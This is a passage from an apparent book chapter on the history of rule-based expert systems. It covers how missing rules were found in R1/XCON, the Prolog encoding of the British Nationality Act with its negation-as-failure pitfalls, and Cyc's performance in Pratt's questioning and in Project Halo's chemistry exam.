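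The checker can also make the opposite error and warn about a row that needs no rule. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa et al., 1984), a book chapter, gives as examples pregnant men, who don't exist by definition, and alcoholic infants, who don't exist because of how infants live. Only someone who knows about people can delete these rows, so an expert had to decide which of the possible gaps were real. The researchers planned to store the expert's reasons so that the checker would leave such combinations out of later tables.

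When they discussed why no rule could apply to one meaningless row, they realized that several yes-or-no quantities were different values of a single quantity. For example, if a visit is the first, a follow-up or the last, three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, and only three of them make sense. A single question with three answers gives only those three rows.

Later checkers looked for other signs of an omission. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes CHECK, a program for expert systems built with a tool from Lockheed. Besides missing rules, it searched for dead-end clauses, which are conditions that no rule can establish and that the system can't ask the user about. In the penicillin program, deleting the allergy rule makes "allergic" a dead end, so this kind of check would have caught the omission before Ben came to harm.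 But if another rule inferred an allergy from a skin test, "allergic" would no longer be a dead end, and the check would miss the omission.

### How R1 configured a computer

An ONCOCIN table is possible because a protocol limits what can affect a dose. R1's task, configuring Digital's computers, had no such limits. Customers chose from a long list of parts, so most of the computers Digital sold were one of a kind. In May 1979 the list for the VAX-11/780, the first model R1 handled, had 420 components, and a typical system used about 90. Someone had to decide where each part would go and work out what the customer had forgotten to order. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for this, without success. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how R1, a rule-based program, did better.

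R1 kept descriptions of the ordered parts, and of what it had assembled so far, in a working memory. Each rule applied to one stage of the job and listed the conditions for using it. One rule applied when R1 was placing modules in a box, had chosen a certain module for connecting terminals, and had found enough free slots of the right type. The rule made R1 check whether there was also panel space for the module.

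At each step, R1 found all the rules whose conditions were met and applied one. This changed the working memory, and therefore which rules could be applied next. If two rules could be applied and one used all the information the other used, plus more, R1 chose that one, on the assumption that it was written for a special case. An order took about 1,000 steps, and each step had three possible continuations on average. R1 hardly ever had to undo a step, because the rules contained enough knowledge to pick the right continuation.

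McDermott had expected to need rules that checked whether each stage was finished, and others that recognized a faulty configuration and helped R1 recover from it. He came to think neither kind was necessary. When no more rules for the current stage applied, R1 had done everything it could there and went on to the next. When he and his colleagues rewrote the program in 1980, they removed about 100 rules that had only tested whether a stage was finished.

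That is sound reasoning as long as no rules are missing. If the rule for fitting a certain part is missing, R1 also has no more rules to apply and goes on to the next stage. If the missing rule is for a special case, R1 applies the general rule instead and may put the part in the wrong place. The procedure does not distinguish either case from a finished job.

R1 was far better at noticing a missing part than a missing rule, because it had rules about which parts need which others but none about which rules it needed. About a fifth of the orders were incomplete, and R1 added whatever they needed. The factory complained about this, which surprised McDermott because adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building the program. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it had no use for diagrams that included parts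 nobody had ordered. McDermott changed R1 to configure such orders twice. The first time, it added the missing parts and recorded which ordered components needed them. The second time, it left those components out. This gave the factory diagrams it could use and a record of what was missing.

### Twelve mistakes in fifty orders

The first version of R1, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed from its mistakes that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, and he concluded that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

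He got that knowledge by showing R1's output to Digital's experts. When an expert found a mistake, discussing it usually produced one rule to correct it and several others that came to mind. McDermott thought that experts could supply much of what they knew only after seeing a program go wrong. The experts had sworn that they had told him everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules. The experts were wrong, and the 1980 version replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

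In October and November 1979, six experts examined R1's work on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. R1 made 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the orders were right. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that Digital's human configurers didn't work out at all. The experts were impressed, and Digital decided to use R1 regularly. People there expected it would soon get at least 90% of orders right.

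At first, the man who had previously configured the VAX orders checked R1's diagrams before technicians built anything from them. As R1 spread to other factories, Digital gave its supervisors a form for reporting problems. From May to December 1980, they sent one in for about 40% of orders. An engineer looked into each report and found that the causes fell into five groups of roughly equal size:

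- a wrong description of a component in the database
- wrong configuration knowledge
- missing configuration knowledge
- an error in the order as someone had typed it in
- no problem at all, because the person reporting it was confused

If each report concerned one problem, missing rules affected about 8% of orders and wrong rules another 8%. Including wrong component descriptions, R1's own knowledge was at fault in about 24% of orders. The earlier 12 mistakes in 50 orders also come to 24%, although the engineers had corrected all of those. McDermott attributed the continuing errors to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The orders had also become more complex in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

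The reports on missing knowledge led to about 100 new rules by the end of the year. Suwa and colleagues' checker could hardly have found these in advance. Their method requires a list of every situation that calls for a decision, and 420 components already make 87,990 pairs. Most of those pairs need no rule, and some rules depend on where R1 has already put several other parts. Report forms could reveal only gaps that came up in actual orders, but they didn't require such a list and could reveal conditions that nobody had thought of.

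### Rules for new products

| Date | Number of rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | first version, for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | special situations and more kinds of component |
| June 1980 | 500 | a rewrite that removed tests and repetition |
| December 1980 | 850 | missing knowledge and new tasks |
| 1987 | 6,200 | seven years of growth |

Only about 100 of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980 filled gaps revealed by problem reports. The others mostly let R1 do tasks it hadn't been meant to do before. About 100 handled orders for many nearly identical computers to be arranged for a particular purpose, because the original rules were all written for typical use. Another 100 were for planning the layout of the customer's room. Until then, R1 had placed the cabinets in a straight line in a room of unlimited length, so it couldn't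 work out exactly how long some of the cables had to be. That assumption did little harm in the factory, but it mattered once Digital planned to use R1 in its sales offices, where people knew about the customer's room.

A new product can make an old rule incomplete. Suppose all of Digital's disk drives use the same cable, and one rule adds that cable for every drive. The rule's author has no reason to mention the drive's model. When Digital brings out a drive with a different connector, the rule still applies and R1 adds the wrong cable, because the rule now lacks a condition that it didn't need before. It would be easier to catch a missing rule for a new type of part. If no rule applied to the part, R1 would leave it out of the diagrams, and a supervisor could notice the omission by comparing them with the order.

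McCarthy complained of this brittleness. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that these systems' rules often don't specify the limits of the knowledge in them. The product catalogue from the year the cable rule was written, for example, sets that rule's limits.

By 1987, R1 was known as XCON. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but changing it was becoming harder, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language, RIME, largely to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) called the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach.

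McDermott had seen an early sign of this when he rewrote the program in 1980. Adding rules one at a time had been easy, since each rule stated when it applied and rarely forced him to change another. But the program had become convoluted, with some knowledge repeated in several places and, in some cases, many rules where one general rule would have been enough. He removed about 150 rules by simplifying and generalizing, and expected R1 to need another rewrite eventually.

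### A program that is never finished

McDermott did not think R1's rules would ever be complete. In 1981 he wrote that "R1 will always make mistakes" and worried that many of its supporters at Digital hadn't understood this. They thought of R1 as a program, which by definition has no bugs once it is finished, while he thought of it as an expert, who is never finished while alive. He had convinced people that R1 needed a long apprenticeship, but he doubted they had accepted that it would still make mistakes afterward.

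The comparison makes R1 look slightly better than it was, because an expert learns from her own mistakes and R1 learned nothing by itself. Digital planned a group of 12 people to support it in its first year, including five to maintain and develop the program and three to collect data about components. But McDermott's prediction doesn't depend on the comparison, because if half the rules need changing every year, even a complete rule base would soon have gaps again.

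McDermott also asked whether a large company would give real responsibility to a program it knew was fallible, and Digital did. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University lecture page, R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and people reckoned that it saved Digital $25 million a year. According to a University of Auckland course text, Digital itself claimed savings of about $40 million a year, and the program had cost many millions to develop. Both accounts are second-hand, and the gap between the two figures suggests that nobody measured the savings very precisely.

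Even at that accuracy, 80,000 orders would include between 1,600 and 4,000 with mistakes. Digital could tolerate these mistakes because a wrong cable might delay an installation, sometimes by weeks, but the company could send another one. Each mistake that a supervisor reported could also become a new rule. ONCOCIN's builders could not rely on reported mistakes to find missing rules, because a patient would already have received the wrong dose by the time anyone reported it.

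## The British Nationality Act as a logic program

McDermott had to get most of R1's knowledge from people at Digital, but someone programming a law can start from its published text. In the summer of 1983, a group at Imperial College London tried this with the *British Nationality Act 1981*, which made new rules about who is a British citizen and came into force on 1 January 1983. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) wrote that the main difficulty in building an expert system, getting knowledge out of an expert, is almost absent with legislation. Their co-author Robert Kowalski was a founder of logic programming, which uses a set of logical clauses as a program.

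The group wanted to test whether Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, could express and apply a law, and did not intend to build a finished product. They chose this Act partly because it was controversial and they hoped formal definitions might clarify the dispute. It was also fairly self-contained and had no case law yet.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without help from a lawyer. The whole translation came to about 500 rules. The group's microcomputer had too little memory for all of them, so by December they were running about 150, which dealt with how people acquire citizenship. They tested these rules on a limited number of real and invented people and reported no error rate.

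### From section 1 to a set of clauses

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if the father or mother is a British citizen, or is settled in the country, at the time of the birth. "Settled" roughly means living there with no limit on how long one may stay. Slightly simplified, the group's clauses for this are:

```
acquires(x, d, section 1.1)
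    if  born-in-UK(x) and born-on(x, d) and in-force(d)
        and qualifying-parent(x, d)

qualifying-parent(x, d)  if  parent(z, x) and citizen(z, d)
qualifying-parent(x, d)  if  parent(z, x) and settled(z, d)

citizen(x, e)
    if  alive(x, e) and acquires(x, d, s) and d is not later than e
        and not ceased(x, d, e)
```

The first clause gives the date d on which x becomes a citizen and the section that makes x one. The last clause gives x's status on a later date e, and requires that x has not renounced citizenship or lost it through an official decision between the two dates. Further clauses supply what any reader of the Act already knows, such as that mothers and fathers are parents. The condition "alive" makes citizenship end at death, a fact about people that MYCIN had no place to record.

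The group's first version recorded neither the date nor the section. They found they needed both when they reached section 1(3), which entitles some children to register as citizens later, but only if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2).

Other sections of the Act revealed omissions that would have made the program miss some citizens and wrongly grant citizenship to other people. Section 48 allows a parent who died before the child's birth to count in certain circumstances, so a program without it would miss some citizens. Section 50(9) treats a woman as the mother of all her children but a man as the father only of his legitimate ones. Without that condition, the program would give citizenship to a child whose only qualifying parent was a father not married to the mother. The group then had to revise every rule about parents because, under section 47, a couple's later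 marriage can make their child legitimate, so whether x is y's parent under the Act depends on the date.

Sergot and his co-authors admitted that programmers would normally call this trial and error bad practice. They compared it to choosing axioms, since mathematicians can prove theorems rigorously from axioms but have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms. The group could at least find missing rules more easily than R1's developers, because they could read the next section of the act instead of waiting for a customer's order to go wrong. But by the time they had hundreds of rules, they found that whether a change was easy to make depended mostly on luck.

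### A missing fact about a father

In the paper's main example, Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, and his father is William. On 31 December 1982, William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies, the older form of citizenship, and had the right to live in Britain. Section 11(1) therefore made him a British citizen when the Act came into force the next day. So Peter had a qualifying parent and was a citizen from birth.

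Suppose that the program takes its facts from a file, and that someone forgot to enter William's old citizenship. Suppose also that Peter's mother was neither a citizen nor settled when he was born, and that the file contains nothing to show that William was settled. Asked whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, the program works backward:

1. Peter is a citizen if he acquired citizenship and has not lost it since.
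2. Under section 1(1), he acquired it if one of his parents qualified on 3 May 1983.
3. William qualified if he was a British citizen on that date.
4. Under section 11(1), he was one if he had the old citizenship on 31 December 1982. The file has no such fact, so this fails.
5. William's other possible routes to citizenship fail too, as does the attempt to prove that he was settled.
6. Peter's mother doesn't qualify, and no other section makes Peter a citizen.

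At this point the program has failed to prove from the file that Peter is a citizen. Under negation as failure, that satisfies the condition "not a citizen" in any other rule, including section 1(3). If Peter's mother becomes settled in Britain while he is a child and applies to register him, the program will conclude that he is entitled to register as a citizen. In fact he is not entitled to register, because he has been a citizen since birth. An official would see an ordinary favourable decision, with no sign that it depended on a gap in his father's record.

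Negation as failure can also work in the applicant's favour. Section 11(2) excludes certain people from the citizenship that section 11(1) gives, and the group wrote this as an exception clause. If the program can't prove that the exclusion applies to William, it treats him as a citizen. Sergot and colleagues thought this natural for exceptions, and people usually read a general rule followed by a list of exclusions the same way. But if the fact that would exclude William is missing, the program wrongly treats both him and Peter as citizens.

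"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" states that negation as failure is justified where the closed-world assumption is reasonable. It acknowledges that the assumption could fail for rules as well as facts, since it is "notoriously difficult in law" to find every provision that might bear on a case. A theorem prover for ordinary negation could instead leave a question open, as QA3 did, but such provers were much less efficient.

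### Asking the user

The real program ran inside APES, an extension of Prolog that could prompt the user for facts instead of relying on a file, and explain why each was needed. In the published extract from Peter's case, the program prompts the user with 13 questions, including who Peter's father is, whether William was adopted, and whether Peter has ever renounced his citizenship. None is about his mother, because one qualifying parent is enough.

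Where the file version would have failed silently, APES prompts the user to say whether William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies. This prompt is as good as a level 3 report and comes before any decision, but it only helps if the user knows the answer. The user in the extract answers each "Is it true that" question with yes or no. Someone who types "no" because they can't find William's papers makes the same false denial that negation as failure would have produced.

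The group also used questions in place of missing definitions. They could write and test a rule that mentioned "settled" before anyone had defined the word, because the program would prompt the user to say whether the person was settled. A partly written definition is riskier. Before the group added section 48, the program already had clauses for "qualifying parent", so it could try only those and wrongly reject a child whose father had died before the birth.

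The Act uses phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The group chose the simplest treatment, which was to assume that such a condition holds and attach it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Like STUDENT's printed assumptions, this shows the user what the conclusion depends on. The group also considered rules of thumb based on earlier cases, but it left these for later work.

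COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), a review by a research project on law and computing, points out that only courts and tribunals can settle the meaning of vague terms with authority. If the program relies on the user to interpret such a term, its conclusion may therefore have no legal force.

### Abandoned infants

Section 1(2) covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom, about whom there may be hardly any facts to enter into the program. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats such a baby as born in the country, after the Act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or settled. The baby is therefore a citizen under section 1(1).

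The Act's rule for abandoned newborns and negation as failure both lead to a conclusion when a proof is missing, but the conclusions are opposite. Suppose someone finds a newborn girl, Nora, in a London park in 1984, and nobody ever learns who her parents are.

| | Negation as failure | Section 1(2) |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be proved | that a parent qualifies | that neither parent qualifies |
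| Conclusion about Nora without that proof | she has no qualifying parent | she has a qualifying parent |
| Who chose this presumption | the designers of the programming language | Parliament |

Parliament's presumption determines who should benefit when the facts are unavailable. The programming language applies its own presumption to any statement after "not", mainly because this is easy to compute. Nobody has considered what that presumption would mean for a child without parents.

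The group's first clause for section 1(2) put the legal presumption into a condition with two negations:

not [Nora was not born to a qualifying parent].

In ordinary logic, the two negations cancel out, so somebody would have to prove that Nora has a qualifying parent. Treating both as negation as failure also gives the wrong result. The program can't prove that Nora has a qualifying parent, so it accepts that she was not born to one. The outer "not" then fails, and the program concludes that Nora is not a citizen. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" notes that this is the opposite of the Act's intended result.

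Section 1(2) requires a default in Reiter's sense, a rule that concludes P if there is no proof of "not P". Prolog could not express this directly, so the group looked for positive statements that meant the same as the inner negations. "Not born in the U.K." became "born outside the U.K.", which a foreign birth certificate can prove. For the parents, they wrote a clause that requires the program to identify both father and mother and show that neither qualifies. Nobody can identify Nora's parents, so this proof fails, the outer "not" succeeds, and the program now concludes that she is a citizen.

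If both parents are known, the program still has to establish that neither was a citizen or settled. To define "not a British citizen" with explicit rules, the group would have had to go through every way of becoming a citizen and state how a person could fail to qualify. The Act was too large for that, so they had the program ask the user, who could run a separate consultation about each parent before answering.

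That last option can reintroduce the language's presumption. Suppose the police find Nora's parents, but her father was a tourist and her mother's papers are lost. A user who consults the program about the mother may learn only that it can't prove she was a citizen or settled. If the user takes this as a "no", Nora loses her citizenship, although nobody has shown that her mother didn't qualify.

Writing these clauses also exposed two omissions in the Act. It does not state when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. Reading section 1(2) together with section 1(1) suggests the date of birth, but this may be unknown, so the group used the date the baby was found. The Act also makes no provision for cases where the parents appear later and turn out not to qualify. The program would then withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen, because its reasoning is non-monotonic. The group thought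 the drafters had not foreseen this problem, and a programmer cannot decide for Parliament whether a child should lose her citizenship in this way.

### Declaring a definition complete

Kowalski returned to these problems three years later in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. He wrote that negation as failure supplies the "only if" halves of all definitions "whether or not they are intended". The clauses state that a person is a citizen if certain conditions hold, and the program treats everyone else as a non-citizen.

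For citizenship itself, the law intends the Act's rules to be complete. Section 37(4) provides that nobody can be a British citizen, or hold one of the related statuses, except under the Act. Kowalski proposed that whoever writes the rules should explicitly declare when all the clauses for a property are in place, and that the program should be allowed to use negation as failure only for properties with such a declaration.

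In Peter's case, section 37(4) makes the list of ways to become a citizen complete, but it can't do the same for the file on William. It would therefore justify a declaration for "citizen" but not one for "had the old citizenship". To protect Peter, the program would also have to leave his status open whenever an undeclared fact about his father might still decide it. Kowalski's short paper does not work out how a program would keep track of this.

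Kowalski also discussed exceptions that have no general rule. Under section 50(5), a person who is in the country in breach of the immigration laws doesn't count as "ordinarily resident", but the Act never fully defines that phrase. One method is to find every rule with "ordinarily resident" among its conditions and add "and not in breach". He warned that it is hard to find every such rule in a long text. One of them defines "settled", and if the programmer misses it, a parent who is in Britain illegally could count as settled and pass citizenship to a child.

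### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, who had written a doctoral thesis on legal expert systems before joining a law school in Belfast, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In December 1986 he published *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (Leith, 1986), which started a dispute that reached *The Guardian*. Leith held that legal rules have no fixed meaning for a programmer to copy down before anyone applies them. The sources of law allow different interpretations and contain unstated exceptions, and judges decide which of these count.

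Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, restated the case using interviews that he and John Morison had conducted with barristers. One barrister, who worked on alcohol licensing, said that earlier cases had defined every word of the statute, yet the parties would still pay to argue over tiny points. Another said that the outcome of almost every case depended on the judge. Barristers also valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules. Leith found it ludicrous to imagine two sides in court, each waving a printout that says it should win.

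If he is right, every clause in the program lacks conditions that nobody can list, because they don't exist until a court adds them. For example, a baby found at three weeks old may or may not count as "newborn", and a programmer who sets an age limit has made a legal decision.

"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" had partly answered this objection in May 1986, before Leith published. It said it had not addressed the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning", only the mechanical application of rules to individual cases. But Leith could point to bolder claims, and he quotes Marek Sergot writing in 1982 that a law put into logic can "function as a program which interprets the law".

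Kowalski replied to the criticism in *The Guardian* in April 1987, and he and Sergot gave a longer answer in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They defended programs with one fixed interpretation for uses such as the routine administration of complicated laws. For vague or ambiguous laws, they proposed programs that hold several interpretations, which may conflict. They thought such programs would also be better for testing draft legislation and for advising citizens. This proposal accepts part of Leith's point, since a member of the public needs to know that a word is open to dispute.

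Richard Susskind, who worked on legal expert systems, argued that Leith had attacked the wrong claim. Legal theorists who defend rules need only hold that some cases are clear, even if no rule is clear in every case. Leith had already given examples of apparently clear cases that courts had decided unexpectedly. Leith's interviews are weaker evidence on this point, because barristers mostly see cases that somebody thought worth disputing, and Peter's case would probably not be disputed once his father's papers were found.

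But a program with a single interpretation can't detect an unclear case. If the user answers "yes" when asked whether the three-week-old baby was a newborn, the program will conclude that she is a citizen, just as it did for Peter, and its explanation will list "newborn" as an established fact.

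## Cyc and Project Halo: writing down the missing knowledge

The Imperial College group had to add a clause saying that mothers and fathers are parents, because Parliament assumed that anyone reading the Act would know this. In July 1984, Doug Lenat began trying to write down everything that writers assume their readers already know. He worked at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and called his project Cyc, from "encyclopedia".

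In *CYC-O*, a WIRED interview, Lenat recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost all the subfields of AI were "hitting the same brick wall". Programs without common sense were brittle, as McCarthy had complained, and Lenat also used MYCIN as an example. When a case falls outside a human specialist's rules, the specialist uses more general knowledge or a similar case, but an expert system has neither to fall back on. Lenat hypothesized that a large enough store of everyday facts would give it something to fall back on.

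An encyclopedia contains many facts, but it leaves out what its readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat wanted Cyc to have both the facts and this unstated knowledge, and most of the work went into the unstated knowledge.

McCarthy's cholera patient shows how the cure was supposed to work. Suppose MYCIN could also use these premises:

- Cholera makes a patient lose a lot of water.
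- A person who loses too much water dies, often within days.
- A drug that takes two weeks can't cure someone who dies in the first week.

From these premises, a program could deduce that tetracycline alone may not save the patient. None of them is specialist knowledge about antibiotics, and all of them would be useful to other programs. The economic argument for Cyc was that builders of expert systems would no longer have to start from nothing, and could add a new entry by copying a similar one and changing what was different.

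Before the project began, Lenat and several colleagues, including Marvin Minsky, estimated that it would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. Lenat planned to build the knowledge base over a decade.

### How Cyc stores what it is told

Cyc's language, CycL, is a form of logic. Three simple statements look like this:

```
(isa Alfred Person)
(genls Person Animal)
(genls Bread Food)
```

They mean that Alfred is a person, that every person is an animal, and that all bread is food. Rules have variables and conditions, like the clauses in the penicillin program. CycL can also express statements about statements, for instance that Alfred believes something false.

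Lenat's team gave up trying to make the whole knowledge base consistent and divided it into contexts called microtheories. Each has its own assumptions, so there is no contradiction if vampires exist in a microtheory for the novel *Dracula* and not in one for modern Romania. Microtheories also save work, because the team can state once that everything in a chemistry microtheory happens at room temperature instead of adding that condition to each rule. But a program then has to pick the right microtheory for each question, which is another form of Bar-Hillel's problem of relevance.

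Most statements in Cyc are defaults. The team first used numerical certainty factors, as in MYCIN, but dropped them because people entering rules had no consistent way to choose between, say, 0.92 and 0.95. Instead, Cyc collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. If nobody has entered an exception, it finds only the argument in favour, as in Ben's case.

Lenat (1995) reported that after a decade and about 100 person-years of work, Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. The project had moved to a new company, Cycorp, in January 1995. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp claimed "tens of millions" of rules after 35 years. By then the project had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and cost about $200 million. The axiom and rule counts are hard to compare, because a single fact about Alfred and a general rule about all living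 things may each count as one entry.

Lenat gave examples to show why Cyc needed everyday knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If we replace "feared" with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Readers work this out from facts about police and demonstrations that neither sentence states. Lenat also thought that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions, but he was wrong in the long run, since language models trained to predict text now interpret sentences like these reliably.

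### Pratt's questions

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc directly, in a short session in 1994, around the time the project was preparing to become a business. He had prepared a list of questions but never got to ask them, according to *CYC: Building HAL*, a later summary of the visit. Cyc impressed him as an experiment but seemed too unstable to work outside a narrow range of tasks.

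The questions he did ask were very simple. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a second-hand email account of the visit, gives two examples. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food but could not tell that bread isn't a drink. It also contained the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation. Yet Pratt told Stanford Magazine that Cyc "doesn't know that you die without food", although it did contain the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities.

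The failure on bread came from one missing statement, that food and drink are normally different things. In CycL it would be roughly

```
(disjointWith Food Drink)
```

With this line, Cyc could have inferred that bread is not a drink, that rice is not tea, and that cheese is not beer. If it had 500 kinds of food and 100 kinds of drink, the line would cover 50,000 pairs. This is a good argument for Lenat's method, because the number of facts a program can use grows much faster than the number someone has to type. The line would have to be a default that allows exceptions, though. Soup is arguably both food and drink, and under a strict rule Cyc would wrongly infer that it is not one or the other.

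Cyc seems to have contained the facts that people without food get hungry and that starvation kills, but not the connection between them. If nobody had entered that prolonged hunger leads to starvation, Cyc could infer "hungry" from "no food" but could not go on to infer death. A person checking the knowledge base could easily read both facts and supply the connection without noticing that it was missing.

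Neither failure was a confident wrong answer. Like QA3, Cyc left the question open, so a user could see that it had no answer.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from a few questions in one session, since Pratt chose them himself and a critic can always find a gap in a large knowledge base. But these gaps were in the most basic facts about human life, which the team had been working on for ten years. A visitor should not have found them so quickly if the team had been entering the most widely useful knowledge first. Pratt was still doubtful when he spoke to the magazine, although Cyc by then had about three times as many assertions as in 1994.

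### A chemistry exam for three programs

Project Halo tested Cyc more carefully. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about much of science and explain its answers. In 2002 it began a six-month pilot to find out what existing technology could do. Three teams had four months to encode about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Their programs were then tested on an exam that none of the teams had seen.

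Besides Cycorp, there were two teams. One was Ontoprise, a company that used a language similar to Prolog. The other was led by the research institute SRI International and included the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing. All three teams wrote their facts and rules by hand. After the four months, Vulcan locked the programs on its own computers and released the exam. It was modelled on the Advanced Placement (AP) tests that American high school students take for college credit, and had 50 multiple-choice questions and 50 longer ones, with 168 parts in all.

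The programs didn't have to read English. Each team had two weeks to translate the questions into its own formal language, and a committee checked that the translations added no useful information and left nothing out. Three chemistry professors then graded the answer and the explanation separately for every part. *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes SRI's program and reports the results.

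| Team | What it started with | Correct answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | a library of general concepts | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | nothing | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 14,000 concepts from Cyc | 37% | 24% |

SRI's score would have earned a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, which is enough for credit at some good universities and slightly above the average student's grade. The comparison is rough, because the exam covered only part of the syllabus and had no penalty for wrong answers. Still, Vulcan had secretly set a high standard to expose the technology's weaknesses, and all three programs did better than it expected. *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, from UT-Austin's Knowledge Systems Group, notes that all three graders ranked SRI's program first, though they differed in strictness.

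Each team spent about $10,000 per page to encode the 70 pages, or $700,000 in total. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million to encode, and Vulcan wanted to cover most of science.

Ontoprise's experience shows how much a textbook leaves out. Its engineers first encoded the text without looking at Vulcan's 50 sample questions, and the program could then handle only about 30% of them. They revised the knowledge base until it handled about 70%, but the program scored 44% on the real exam. Some of the drop came from harder questions, including some that Vulcan had deliberately set beyond the syllabus. But the engineers had probably also filled only the gaps that the sample questions revealed, just as fixes to R1 filled the gaps that problem reports revealed.

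### Did Cyc's extra facts help?

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others. If a lack of general knowledge makes programs brittle, Cycorp should have had an advantage, at least on questions outside the core of the syllabus. Twenty-five of the longer questions tested this, because they required explanations in words and sometimes a little common sense. One was why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water doesn't.

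The organizers expected Cyc's many thousands of concepts to help on these questions and were surprised when they didn't. SRI did clearly better, and Cycorp could not show any measurable benefit from the additional knowledge anywhere in the exam.

Cyc's size also slowed it down, much as useless theorems slowed down the Logic Theorist. In the first run, Ontoprise's program took about two hours and SRI's about five, while Cycorp's ran for more than twelve before it ran out of time. After repairs, Ontoprise's took nine minutes and Cycorp's about 27 hours. The number of facts explains only part of this difference.

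Several facts weaken the result as evidence against Lenat. The exam was mostly about chemistry, and knowing that people die without food doesn't help calculate the concentration of an acid. SRI had four chemists to help write its rules, while Cycorp had none. Cyc also lost marks for long explanations, even when they were correct. Some ran to more than 16 pages because Cyc explained every step of the arithmetic, and one grader wrote that the calculations were "correct but once again buried".

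Cycorp also lost marks on the multiple-choice questions because its program didn't guess when its premises couldn't settle the answer. The program first tried to prove one of the five options. If that failed, it tried to rule options out. Sometimes two or more remained, and it gave all of them as its answer, which earned no marks. This is a bad exam strategy, since a guess between two options would be right half the time. But a chemist deciding whether to trust the program would find the full list more useful than a guess, because it shows how much the premises can settle.

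The explanations could also help a user catch wrong answers, because the programs could rarely justify those convincingly. A chemist who read the explanation would often have noticed that something was wrong, though a student might not have.

### Why the programs lost marks

Before the exam, the teams had agreed on a classification of the ways such programs fail. Afterward, they assigned a cause to every lost mark. The main problems they found in the knowledge itself were false rules, overlooked assumptions, and descriptions at the wrong level of detail. They also found that the programs explained their answers badly, and that nobody could predict how a program would slow down as it grew.

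Barker and colleagues give examples from SRI's program. With a gap that affected several of the teams, they show how different the repairs would have to be:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | few rules about net ionic equations | add rules |
| False rule | only positive ions can be Lewis acids | correct the rule |
| Hidden assumption | ionic equations are always about chemicals in solution | add a condition |
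| Missing method of reasoning | no way to compare two concepts | write a new procedure |

Only the first of these is a shortage of facts. The false rule came from engineers who misunderstood the chemistry. Boron trifluoride, for example, is a Lewis acid with no charge, so the program would have rejected a true statement no matter how many other facts it had. The hidden assumption failed on a question about a chemical heated to 300°C. Leaving it unstated was the same kind of omission as leaving out the condition "bacterial" in Cleo's case. A microtheory for solutions could have included this assumption, but someone would first have had to notice that they were making it.

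The exam question in the last row was about the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. All three programs contained the knowledge needed to work this out, but none had a procedure for doing it.

Some failures don't fit neatly into one row. Another question that defeated all three programs was about phenol, a very weak acid. It gave the acid's equilibrium constant, K = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a concentration c of 10⁻⁵ moles per litre. It asked for the pH, whether the value was acceptable, and if not, what might have gone wrong. The usual shortcut for the concentration of hydrogen ions is

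[H⁺] = √(K × c) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸,

which gives a pH of 7.4. That can't be right, because a pH above 7 means that the solution is alkaline, and adding an acid to pure water doesn't make it alkaline. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that water produces by itself. Normally they make no difference, but here they outnumber those from the phenol. Including them gives

[H⁺] ≈ √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁷,

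and a pH of 6.97.

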